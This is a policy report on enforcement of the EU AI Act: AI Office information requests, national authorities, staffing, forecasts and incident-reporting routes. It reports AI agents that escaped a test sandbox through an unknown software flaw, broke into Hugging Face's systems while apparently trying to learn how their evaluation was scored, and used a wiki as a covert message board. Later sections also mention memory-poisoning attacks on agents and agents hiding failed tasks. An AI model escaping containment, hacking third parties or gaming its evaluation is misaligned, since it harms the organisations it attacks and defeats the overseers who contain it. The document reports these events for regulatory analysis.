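Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the safety questions went to some developers of the "most advanced" models. The Commission asked how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release.

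The copyright questions went to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said that the Commission had contacted developers that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that the companies are in the US, Europe and Asia but doesn't separate the questions about copyright from those about safety. The figure of more than 30 is therefore a poor guide to how many developers had to explain their safety practices.

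The date and some of the contents of the requests come from Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. He writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties.

OpenAI and Anthropic may not have received the August requests. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. KIberblick, citing the news agency Agence Europe, reports that the requests went mainly to companies that had no informal exchange with the Office. If so, the first round is weak evidence of how the Office treats the companies whose models worry it most.

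Mätzler reports that the document was titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law and under the Digital Services Act, a company can ignore a simple request without risking a fine, but it can be liable for a misleading answer. The Commission can then repeat the questions in a binding decision, after which the company can also be fined for not replying. Euractiv describes a similar sequence for the AI Act, with a second request before any fine for not replying. The Act looks stricter, because Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request under Article 91 and doesn't mention simple requests. The Commission seems to have chosen the gentler procedure, although nothing in that Article obviously required it to.

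Providers may also have become more cooperative because they knew the Commission's powers were coming. Before August, access to models was voluntary. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model. Anthropic declined a meeting about its Mythos model with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP quotes Regnier as saying that once the Commission's powers began, it would ensure it got access to Mythos if needed. By 10 September, ENISA was testing both Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, KIberblick reports. The timing suggests that the new powers influenced Anthropic, but it may have had other reasons to agree.

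### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal cybersecurity evaluation in a supposedly closed environment when two of its models used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet. They then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the evaluation group METR (August 2026), found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

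OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly and reported it to the AI Office. Days later, Anthropic said its models had got into the systems of three organisations during tests. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had done the same to three companies (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

OpenAI's safety duties had applied for almost a year when the break-in happened, but the Commission could not fine model providers until 2 August. Because the break-in ended in July, OpenAI could argue that a fine for it would be retroactive. The Commission could more easily defend a fine for failings that continued into August, such as inadequate containment of models under test.

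Late reporting could be an easier case to prove. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report. Regnier wouldn't say when the report had arrived. KIberblick cites reporting by The Next Web that OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly.

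But not every escape is a "serious incident" under the Act, whose definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights obligations. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that future incidents may fall outside the duty. An obvious candidate would be a model that escapes, does no harm and is caught, although safety researchers would very much want to know about it.

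### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of AI models before their release. Tests in real-world conditions are not exempt, but the Act defines these as planned tests of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. That definition poorly fits agents that break out of a laboratory. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research and development before release.

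Commission officials and people familiar with their thinking have suggested three ways around the exemption:

- **Internal use can count as release.** The Commission told MLex that a company's own use of a model, including tests like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, might amount to placing it on the market. It would decide case by case. The Act's recitals give this some support, since they exclude purely internal use only if it isn't essential to a product for others and doesn't affect people's rights. This reading goes furthest, because it could cover a test in which nothing escapes.
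- **The escape ends the exemption.** An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission "won't enforce in the testing phase" but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Under this reading, the Office could act only after the escape.
- **The company assessed its risks badly.** People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, as Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports. Article 55 supports this, because it requires providers to address risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use. The argument works best against a company that already sells a model with systemic risk.

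In the same Euronews report, which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises, Scannell says it is "a bit of a stretch" to count an escape as a release. He argues that the law's drafters never envisaged agents escaping during tests. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, thinks a case-by-case approach leaves too much legal uncertainty, and would want the Act updated if the exemption turned out to cover such escapes. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute answers that the Act can't leave a "regulatory black hole" around experimental agents that have started operating in the real world.

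The exemption's wording favours Scannell if a model is unreleased, at least until it escapes. But it is unclear whether both models at Hugging Face were unreleased. MLex describes them that way, while Stan calls one of them, Sol, OpenAI's flagship, which suggests that it was already on sale. If Sol was on the EU market in July, the exemption for testing before release wouldn't cover it, and the Commission wouldn't need any of the three arguments for Sol.

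### Which other authorities could have acted

Authorities other than the AI Office could have investigated the break-in, mostly under laws that have no exemption for testing AI.

| Authority | Legal basis | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office, for the model | AI Act, Articles 55, 91 to 93 and 101 | Powers began on 2 August; exemption for testing |
| AI Office, for the AI system | AI Act, Article 75 | The agents under test were not a product on sale |
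| National market surveillance authorities | AI Act, Article 74 | Same obstacle; OpenAI made both the model and the system |
| Data protection authorities | GDPR | Relevant only if personal data was involved; Ireland leads on OpenAI |
| Police and prosecutors | National laws against hacking | Offences usually require intent, and perhaps nobody intended the attack |

A data protection authority could have asked how well both companies had protected personal data, and it already had the power to fine them in July. Criminal law is harder to apply, because EU countries must criminalise intentional attacks on computer systems, but OpenAI's staff had set up an evaluation and had apparently not told the agents to attack anyone. Prosecutors in different countries could easily disagree about whether careless containment is a crime. Differences in national enforcement could therefore affect a frontier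 model before its release, even though the AI Act centralises enforcement of the duties on model providers.

Private lawsuits are another possibility. A legal nonprofit is suing OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

### From questions to possible proceedings

On 9 October Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel, the Act's group of independent experts, that the Office was asking whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 14 October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies at the centre of the incidents, had received requests from the Commission. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office had judged the documents insufficient.

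The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Uuk relayed these questions on 24 November from the news service Rapporteur, which described them as a request for additional information. The questions may come from the October letters or from a later round.

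On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or slip to January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers. The Office doesn't appear to have announced a formal evaluation, a corrective measure or a fine in its first four months of enforcement.

This is slow by the standards of AI development but fairly quick for the Commission. Under the Digital Services Act, it opened its case against X in December 2023 and issued its first fine two years later. At a similar pace, a decision here would come around the end of 2028, by which time OpenAI and Anthropic will have replaced the models involved several times. The Commission has opened no known proceedings against governments that failed to appoint AI authorities. This gives some support to the idea that it is less reluctant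 to confront companies than governments, although major hacking incidents would push any regulator to act.

The Scientific Panel could speed up enforcement by sending the Office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, which can lead to an evaluation. Euronews found that the panel's experts told Virkkunen in October that leading developers were investing in ever more powerful models without adequate safety practices, and that many incidents might be going unreported. If companies don't report incidents, the Office will need to find them through its own tests, whistleblowers or outside researchers.

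### How many people do this work

Reports have mixed up several figures for the Office's staff. The safety unit, which evaluates the most advanced models, had 36 people in July 2026, according to Stan. They are only some of the Office's staff and of the people enforcing the Act in Europe, although AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) suggests that they are the Act's only enforcers. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) gives a total of 71 for the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit, and reports that the Commission expects about 40 more posts across the two during 2027.

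If the Commission fills all these posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people at the end of 2027. The think tank Pour Demain has called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. In September, AI Founders reported that eight think tanks and dozens of experts had made the same demand in an open letter. The Commission does not appear to have answered the letter publicly. Its recruitment plan predates the letter and would cover much of the gap, but some of the new staff will presumably work on AI systems rather than models.

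A staff of 71 is small for the job. Ireland's data protection authority has about four times as many people, though it also has to process thousands of individual complaints. The Office has 60 outside experts on the Scientific Panel and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, but they can't replace engineers who spend weeks testing a model. The Commission's power to request risk reduction also depends on evaluation, so a shortage of evaluators limits its use of that power.

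The alternative is to rely on what providers write about themselves. Uuk reports that in November three organisations, including Pour Demain, urged EU leaders to let the Office verify providers' claims about matters such as computing power and test results. They wanted the Office to follow up its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, market removal and fines.

The AI Office's workload will grow in December 2027, when the high-risk rules for hiring and credit scoring begin and national authorities can start asking it about the models behind those systems. If the Office can't answer within the 30 days allowed, even well-staffed authorities will have trouble finishing their cases, and enforcement will differ less between countries because all of them will be waiting for its answers.

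### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

The Commission's designation of ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act in August 2026 made little difference to who supervises it under the AI Act. The AI Office was already responsible because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model. But the designation makes that responsibility more secure. National authorities supervise some systems built on the provider's own model, but these exceptions don't apply to designated platforms and search engines. The designation would also keep ChatGPT under the Office's supervision if OpenAI built part of the service on another company's model.

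The larger change is under the Digital Services Act itself. OpenAI has its EU base in Ireland, so Ireland's Digital Services Coordinator would otherwise have been mainly responsible for supervising ChatGPT under the Act. The Commission is now in charge, and OpenAI must also assess ChatGPT's risks every year, pay for an independent audit and give researchers access to data. These duties begin four months after the Commission notifies a company of its designation, so around December 2026 for OpenAI. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the limit for breaches of the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models.

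### Complaints and unfinished procedures

People can also bring cases to the Office without going through their government. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists three confidential channels. Anyone can complain about the provider of an AI system that the Office supervises, such as a model maker's own chatbot. People who work with providers of systems or models can report violations through a whistleblower tool. Downstream providers can report the makers of the models they build on.

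The public complaint tool partly makes up for missing national authorities. A user in a country without a single point of contact can still complain to the AI Office about ChatGPT, even though the country's authorities can't make a formal request. But the tool covers AI systems, not models. An organisation hacked by an escaped model would have no obvious way to complain unless it also builds products on the developer's models. It could still contact the Office directly.

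The detailed rules for the Office's cases about AI systems were still a draft in November 2026. They cover matters such as how a company can see the evidence against it and how long the Commission has to bring a case. In Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), Uuk and Eliška Andrš broadly support the draft but want stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information, and equal treatment on time limits. Such details can decide cases, as the annulment of Italy's fine against OpenAI showed. The rules won't apply to any proceedings over the Hugging Face break-in that the Commission brings under the duties for models.

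## What the cases have in common, where they differ, and the forecast they support

The table checks six predictors of uneven enforcement, suggested by the research on compliance, against six cases. "Held" means events went the way the predictor implied, "failed" means they went the other way, and "partly" means the evidence is mixed. A dash means the case doesn't test the predictor. The AI Office isn't included because a single enforcer has no other authority to diverge from.

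| Case | Capacity | Economic stake | Number of authorities | Political conflict | Clear rule | Credible Commission action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product inspections | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Diesel emissions | Failed | Partly | – | – | Held | Partly |
| GDPR cases led by Ireland | Partly | Partly | Partly | – | Partly | – |
| ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok | – | – | Held | – | Held | – |
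| Digital Services Act coordinators | – | – | Partly | Held | Failed | Partly |
| AI Act appointments | Failed | – | Failed | Partly | Failed | Partly |

No predictor held in every case that tested it, and 17 of the 36 cells are empty. Product inspections do not test any of the predictors, because nobody has good comparable figures on staff or on how inspectors choose their targets.

### Which predictors held

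Political conflict was the best-supported factor, though only two cases tested it. It helps explain why governments were late, especially in Poland. Neither case shows whether it also affects how inspectors treat companies.

Clear rules helped authorities agree when judging companies. In the diesel scandal, the arguments were about the vague exception for protecting engines, not the emissions limit. But clear rules didn't make governments act on time, and more than half missed exact deadlines under both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act.

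Capacity explains delay, as in Ireland's GDPR cases, better than it explains leniency. Germany's well-equipped vehicle authority still didn't look for defeat devices.

A country's economic stake in a company seemed to matter most when its own authority decided alone, as Italy's did about Fiat, and less when other countries' authorities could object, as they can under the GDPR.

The number of authorities a country names is a poor guide by itself to how it will enforce the Act. Ireland named 15, and its government said it was among the few countries fully ready to enforce the rules (Kroet, 2025, *Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses' AI Act compliance*). But when many authorities responded to DeepSeek, they did so in many different ways.

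The effect of credible Commission action is the hardest to judge, because the Commission was slow or hesitant in most of the cases, leaving few examples of firm action for comparison. The best hint that such action may work comes from Poland, which named a temporary coordinator six days after the Commission decided to sue, although it gave that coordinator hardly any powers.

The cases also suggest a seventh predictor: whether anyone can correct an authority that does nothing or is too lenient. No other country could withdraw Italy's approval of the Fiats. Under the GDPR, the European Data Protection Board could overrule Ireland, and fines rose. No country had to follow Italy's ban on DeepSeek, and few did anything comparable. This predictor fits more of the cases than any of the other six, but it was chosen after seeing the results, so it deserves less trust than a prediction made beforehand.

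These cases are weak evidence. They are well documented largely because something went wrong, so they can't show how often divided enforcement works well. The same few countries also recur across the cases, and the verdicts in the table are judgement calls made with the outcomes already known. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates six AI governance arrangements on six dimensions and warns that six cases "support pattern identification, not causal inference", which is also true of the cases here.

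### Which obligations are most likely to diverge

The ranking below runs from least to most likely to diverge. It relies mainly on how many authorities decide, how vague the rule is, and whether anybody can correct inaction.

1. **Duties on general-purpose models.** The AI Office alone enforces them. National differences can reach a model only through other laws, for example if a data protection authority orders a company to delete one.

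2. **The model maker's own systems.** The AI Office also supervises these, apart from the exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure. Before it restricts a system on a national market it must notify that country's authority, under the European Union's 2026 amendment, but the authority has no veto. Some unevenness will come from countries that have no single point of contact through which to request action.

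3. **Transparency duties on other firms' systems.** National authorities enforce these, but it is fairly easy to see whether a chatbot tells users that it is AI. The Commission can also adopt common rules if it finds the code of practice on marking and labelling AI content inadequate. Countries will probably differ more in whether they check than in what they conclude.

4. **The December 2026 bans on sexual deepfake systems.** Authorities will agree about an app that advertises "undressing" people. They may not agree about which safeguards are "reasonable and adequate" for an ordinary image generator. Criminal law adds another difference. The amendment requires countries to respect the rule against punishing someone twice for the same conduct, so a user whom one country prosecutes might face only an administrative fine in another.

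5. **High-risk systems built on another company's model.** The requirements are vague, no authority has the lead, and providers can argue that their product isn't high-risk at all. The procedure that makes other countries follow a ban or object to it should limit divergence once somebody acts.

6. **Deployers.** An employer's misuse of a hiring tool usually stays inside one country, so no other authority has a reason to look at it. There are also far more deployers than providers, and each authority will see only a tiny share of them. Fines will differ too, because Germany, for one, has exempted its public bodies.

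7. **Finance, policing, borders, justice and critical infrastructure.** Even the type of authority differs here. Outside finance, the state is often the user as well as the supervisor, and much of the work is secret. The Act also lets each government decide, within limits, whether its police may use live facial recognition in public places. Finance is likely to diverge least in this group, since bank supervisors already cooperate closely.

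The two ends of this ranking are much more certain than the middle. The bans could easily be enforced more uniformly than the transparency duties, because sexual deepfakes attract far more political attention than a missing chatbot notice. Governments disagreed about adding the bans, though. In comments published by the Council of the European Union (2026), Ireland supported using the amendment to add new prohibitions, while Finland opposed anything that might delay it. Finland was objecting over timing and legal certainty, which doesn't suggest that it will enforce the bans weakly.

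### Eight forecasts that can be checked

The probabilities below are this reference's own judgement. Each forecast gives a date and the evidence that would settle it.

1. **By 31 December 2027, the Commission will open infringement proceedings against at least one government over missing or powerless AI Act authorities: 75%.** It is already too late for the Commission to act as fast as it did under the Digital Services Act. If it waits until shortly before companies' main duties begin, as it did under the deforestation law, its letters will go out in autumn 2027. The Commission justified the deforestation letters by calling a competent authority "essential for the effective and uniform implementation and enforcement" of the law, as EUbusiness reports, and that argument fits the AI Act equally well. Late directives are a poor guide, because proceedings over them are almost automatic. In September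 2026 alone, 18 countries received letters about one set of electricity market rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). The countries most concerned are Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece, which had appointed no authorities in June 2026. The Commission's public register of infringement decisions will settle it.

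2. **By 31 December 2028, the Commission will decide to take at least one of these governments to the Court of Justice: 30%.** Under the Digital Services Act, this took between nine and just over twelve months from the first letter, and five of the 13 countries that received letters got that far. Letters sent in autumn 2027 would leave barely enough time. Belgium, Bulgaria and Poland are the likeliest candidates, given their record on similar deadlines. A published decision to refer a case counts, even if the Commission hasn't yet filed it.

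3. **On 2 December 2027, at least five member states will still lack a legally appointed market surveillance authority or notifying authority: 60%.** Five countries were still in breach of the Digital Services Act 23 months after that deadline. By December 2027, the AI Act's deadline will be 28 months old, but governments began more slowly. The start of the high-risk rules that day should push some of them to finish. The six countries in the first forecast matter most, along with those whose plans depend on a bill, such as Poland and the Netherlands. National official gazettes should settle it, because the Commission's list has lagged behind them.

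4. **On 2 August 2027, at least ten member states will have no working AI sandbox: 80%.** The amendment gave governments an extra year for this, moving the deadline from August 2026. More than half of them missed the last two comparable deadlines, and a sandbox takes more work than an appointment. The forecast could fail if many countries share a sandbox, which the law allows. The countries without an AI authority are the most likely to be late. Government announcements or a Commission overview will settle it.

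5. **By 31 December 2028, a national authority or court will have fined a company under the AI Act over a system built on a general-purpose model: 65%.** Italy needed about 19 months to get from its emergency order against OpenAI to a fine. National authorities will have had 29 months since the transparency duties began. Some may start with small fines on small firms, as Slovakia's authority does under the GDPR, which is quicker than taking on a large company. Germany and Italy are the likeliest to go first, or Spain if it completes its law soon. A published decision will settle it, if public evidence shows that the product uses such a model.

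6. **By 31 December 2028, at least ten member states will have published no order or fine against a company under the AI Act: 85%.** Several authorities investigated ChatGPT's launch, and three years later only Italy's had published a final decision. The AI Act puts less pressure on authorities than the GDPR does, because they don't have to decide every complaint. Countries that appointed authorities late are most concerned, but small countries that were punctual, such as Malta and Cyprus, could also be on the list. Authorities' websites and annual reports will settle it. Private warnings don't count.

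7. **By 31 December 2029, two national authorities will have published opposite conclusions about whether the same AI system complies with the same rule: 20%.** The closest precedent is the dispute between Germany and Italy over Fiat. It is more common for one authority to act while the others say nothing, as with DeepSeek. Conflicts are most likely between large markets, such as Germany, France and Italy, or between one of them and the provider's own country. Two published decisions will settle it, or a Commission ruling on an objection.

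8. **By 31 December 2028, there will be public confirmation that a national authority has asked the AI Office for information about a model under Article 75(3): 40%.** This procedure covers only high-risk systems, so most requests will have to wait until December 2027. The chance that somebody makes a request by then is higher, perhaps two in three. But the amendment requires the AI Office to publish its decisions on breaches and commitments, not the requests it receives. Germany and Spain are the likeliest to ask, because they have central bodies with AI specialists. An annual report, a summary of an AI Board meeting or an answer to a parliamentary question will settle it.

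If these probabilities are about right, four or five of the eight forecasts should come true. But the forecasts aren't independent. If governments suddenly hurry, several will fail together. Another postponement of the high-risk rules would make the first, seventh and eighth less likely, and that's plausible because the EU has already postponed them once.

### The case for convergence

The best argument against these forecasts is that companies may behave uniformly even if authorities don't. OpenAI changed ChatGPT for the whole EU after Italy alone had blocked it. Many downstream products are also built on the same few models, so a change to one model could improve hundreds of hiring tools.

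*A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (2026) examines the pop-ups that ask website visitors to accept tracking. It reports a "spillover effect" that can increase compliance even in countries whose authorities are inactive, such as Slovakia. Slovakia's authority imposes many GDPR fines, so "inactive" presumably refers to cookies. Compliance still differed considerably between countries, and it stagnated in Slovenia, where the authority had few resources for enforcement. Guidelines from the European Data Protection Board had more influence in some countries than in others, and national authorities sometimes contradicted each other.

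Common guidance for the AI Act is also coming. Under the European Union's amendment, the Commission must explain by 1 August 2027 how the high-risk rules fit with existing product laws. By 2 September 2027, it must publish guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after sale. Its draft guidance on serious incidents proposes a common reporting template, according to Buscemi and colleagues. Technical standards should eventually give companies and inspectors the same tests.

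The AI Board may also become more useful. Uuk reports that new rules of procedure will apply from the Board's next meeting, expected in March 2027, and that under them it will elect a chair for two years. If national authorities regularly compare cases there, they could settle many disagreements before anyone publishes a decision.

These arguments are strongest for large products sold across the EU. They are much weaker for a Polish company that sells exam-marking software only to Polish schools, because no foreign authority would examine it. They hardly apply to deployers, since a hospital in Porto won't change how it uses a chatbot just because an inspector fined a hospital in Vienna. Even with guidance on how to judge a system, authorities still need staff to examine it. Most likely, products will become fairly similar across the EU while inspections and penalties remain uneven.

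### Reasons to expect wider divergence

The 2026 amendment centralised supervision of model makers' own systems, but it also removed some measures that would have kept national enforcement consistent. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for providers' plans to monitor their systems after sale. The amendment replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, to give providers more flexibility. It also shortened the public database entry for systems that providers have judged not to be high-risk. Inspectors can still ask for the provider's full assessment, but they will have less information for deciding when to do so.

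Equality bodies and other defenders of fundamental rights now have to request documents through the market surveillance authority. The authority must answer without undue delay, but if it is badly understaffed, it will delay their investigations too. These bodies keep any separate powers they have under national law, which differ from country to country.

The amendment expressly allows countries to differ in one area. Each government may decide whether to permit real-world tests of high-risk AI in products such as cars and aircraft, and must write its own framework if it does. The frameworks have to meet common safety conditions, but a carmaker could still be allowed to test on public roads in one country and not in another.

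Many governments have also divided enforcement internally. Cabas Arráiz counts 72 regulatory bodies in 30 countries and classes two-thirds of those countries as "federated", meaning they spread enforcement across existing authorities. Pinto found a similar division in early national plans, which mostly centralised the notifying authorities but fragmented market surveillance. This is worse for consistency than the reverse would be, because market surveillance authorities will take most decisions about products already on sale.

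### What researchers have predicted

Most published predictions expect trouble but disagree about where it will start. Buscemi and colleagues argue that harmonisation fails "at source" if engineers and lawyers in each country turn the same legal duty into different tests. They propose a shared cycle in which authorities record how they tested each requirement and pass on what they learned. They also cite a review of ten years of financial sandboxes that found limited evidence of benefits to regulation as a whole, so such sharing doesn't happen by itself.

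Gardhouse and colleagues are more worried about AI agents, which can act for long periods with little human supervision. They argue that agents blur the line between the AI Office's responsibilities and those of national authorities, which could delay intervention. Most agents count as AI systems, but not all are high-risk. An agent that books travel one day and screens job applicants the next could therefore become subject to stricter rules without any change to its software. If this prediction is right, the ranking above understates divergence for general-purpose systems, because authorities would first have to agree on which rules apply.

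*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that the authorities running national sandboxes could interpret the Act differently and that companies could exploit the differences. It adds that an approach approved in a sandbox might later conflict with the technical standards. The amendment partly addresses the risk of differing interpretations by requiring the Commission to set common principles for how countries govern their sandboxes. The risk of conflict with the standards remains, because some sandboxes will open before the standards are ready.

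The Regulatory Review's *Responsible Enforcement Will Be Critical to AI Act's Impact* (2024) summarised scholars' concern that the AI Office might have too few trained experts when its powers began. This prediction was about half right, because the Office had a small staff but still used its new powers quickly. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

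Researchers also disagree about how robust the arrangement is. Rost rates the Act's institutional resilience as adequate but cites the legal scholars Smuha and Yeung, who see "signs of serious strain". Rost's criteria for resilience include redundancy and no single point of failure, by which having many authorities is partly an advantage. That seems right for a hiring tool, but not for the duties on models or for deployers, which have no such backup.

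## What divergence would mean for safety

Uneven enforcement matters for safety only where it leaves a danger that better enforcement would have removed. Some dangers of general-purpose AI come from the model itself. The model may be able to help someone make a biological weapon, its developer may lose control of it, or thieves may steal its weights. Other dangers come from how the model is used, as when a company builds an unsafe product on a sound model or an employer uses such a product without competent oversight.

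| Danger | Who can act under the AI Act | What a weak national authority changes |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | AI Office | Very little |
| Loss of control | AI Office | Fewer early signs from ordinary products reach the Office |
| Theft of model weights | AI Office | Very little |
| Unsafe product built on another company's model | National authorities | The product may stay on sale |
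| Poor oversight by deployers | National authorities | Probably nobody else notices |

Only the AI Office enforces the duties on general-purpose AI models, so differences in national enforcement affect risks from the models themselves mainly by changing what the Office learns.

Oversight by deployers is the most vulnerable to divergent enforcement. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that providers of high-risk systems must design them for human oversight and specify suitable measures, but that the Act doesn't clearly oblige deployers to carry out those measures. Deployers mainly have to assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and suspend it if a risk appears. Suppose a benefits office uses an AI agent that processes a thousand claims an hour. One authority might be satisfied with a trained official who has a stop button, while another might ask how many claims the official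 reads.

### Where incident reports go

The AI Act sends reports of serious incidents along several routes.

| Who reports | What | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a model with systemic risk (Article 55) | Serious incidents involving the model | AI Office and, "as appropriate", national authorities |
| Provider of a high-risk system built on another company's model (Article 73) | Serious incidents involving the system | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened |
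| Model maker with its own high-risk system (Article 75(1a)) | Serious incidents involving the system | AI Office, which informs the authority in the provider's home country |
| Deployer of a high-risk system (Article 26(5)) | Serious incidents it identifies | The provider first, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority |

Most chatbots and AI agents aren't high-risk systems, so only the Article 55 route covers them, and only if the underlying model has systemic risk. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) notes that Article 73 has applied since August 2026 but that the high-risk requirements start later. Few providers will therefore have anything to report under Article 73 before December 2027.

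The third route can leave out the authority in the country where the harm happened. Suppose a model maker based in Ireland sells its own exam-marking system, and the system wrongly fails students in Porto. The maker reports to the AI Office, which under the European Union's 2026 amendment must promptly pass the relevant information to Ireland's authority but doesn't have to tell Portugal's. The Portuguese authority would have to hear from the school, which must inform the provider first, as *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains.

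Article 73 requires national authorities to notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident they learn of, whether or not they have acted on it. This brings the reports together only if every authority forwards them, and there is reason to doubt that all will, because some countries probably under-reported their product inspections for years.

Even complete reports might not reveal a fault in a shared model. If an update to one model made twelve companies' products fail in the same way, each in a different country, twelve authorities would each receive one report blaming a different product. The companies may not know that the model is the cause, and Gardhouse and colleagues add that system providers have no specific duty to report what their own investigations find. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, describes two reporting templates that the Commission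 has prepared, one for high-risk systems and one for models with systemic risk, so somebody would have to match reports made on one with reports made on the other.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response and tests them on ten incidents, some real and some partly constructed. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack. The Grok deepfakes, which peaked at about 6,700 images an hour, qualified only because one criterion groups incidents that share a cause. The AI Act has no such rule, and incidents under it are assessed one by one. Lawmakers could model a rule on the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, which requires companies to combine related incidents.

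The same study found that the Act's harm-based definition of a serious incident can miss stolen weights. A developer may learn that someone has copied its model's weights but never find out what the thief does with them. The EU's voluntary code of practice for model providers partly fills this gap. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), signatories must report cybersecurity breaches within five days, which should include stolen weights. The deadline is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Article 55 sets no fixed period for providers that haven't signed, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Meta.

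For the gravest dangers, then, the main weakness is in an EU-wide definition, and 27 excellent national authorities wouldn't fix it.

### Authorities that never ask about the model

A national authority investigating a high-risk system can ask the AI Office for information about the underlying model. The Office also learns from each request. If authorities in four countries ask about the same model within a month, the Office has a good reason to examine it. A weak authority opens few investigations and sends few requests, so the Office learns less from it.

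Nobody can test this directly yet, because the procedure covers only high-risk systems. Indirect evidence suggests the Commission relies on national work, such as the product data behind its fine on Temu. Such information can become scarce when complaints crowd out investigations, as they did at some data protection authorities.

How much information the Office would lose depends on the danger. It learns nothing about biological weapons from a hiring tool that marks down older applicants. But an agent could exceed its permissions or hide a failed task from its user at an insurance company as well as in a laboratory. Such cases would be useful early signs of a loss of control, and they will often occur in products that national authorities supervise.

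Companies may also delete records before an authority asks for them. Pustozerova and colleagues, drawing on 23 experts, explain that an attack on an agent can build up over many steps, for example when false information is planted in its memory. The Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. If an authority takes eight months to open a case, the part of the log that shows how the attack began may be gone. The Act also doesn't explicitly require logs to record what an agent wrote to its memory or which tools it used, so the available evidence will vary between companies.

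### Choosing where to be based

Companies might set up in whichever country has the most lenient authority. The GDPR gives them a strong reason to do so, because the authority in a company's home country leads every cross-border case involving that company. *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) reports that Germany's data protection authorities issued 416 fines in 2024, Spain's 281 and Italy's 140, while a dozen member states each issued fewer than ten.

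Moving to another member state would help a company much less under the AI Act, because the AI Office supervises model makers wherever they are based and no home authority takes the lead on other companies' systems. Moving could still help somewhat, since other authorities may wait for the home authority to act first, and the AI Office informs the home authority about incidents in a model maker's own high-risk systems.

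Little evidence shows that lenient enforcement attracts companies. Google and Facebook opened their Dublin headquarters years before the GDPR applied, when taxes and an English-speaking workforce were more obvious reasons to choose Ireland. Once companies have arrived, though, the country has a reason not to drive them away, so their presence may lead to lenient enforcement more than lenient enforcement attracts them.

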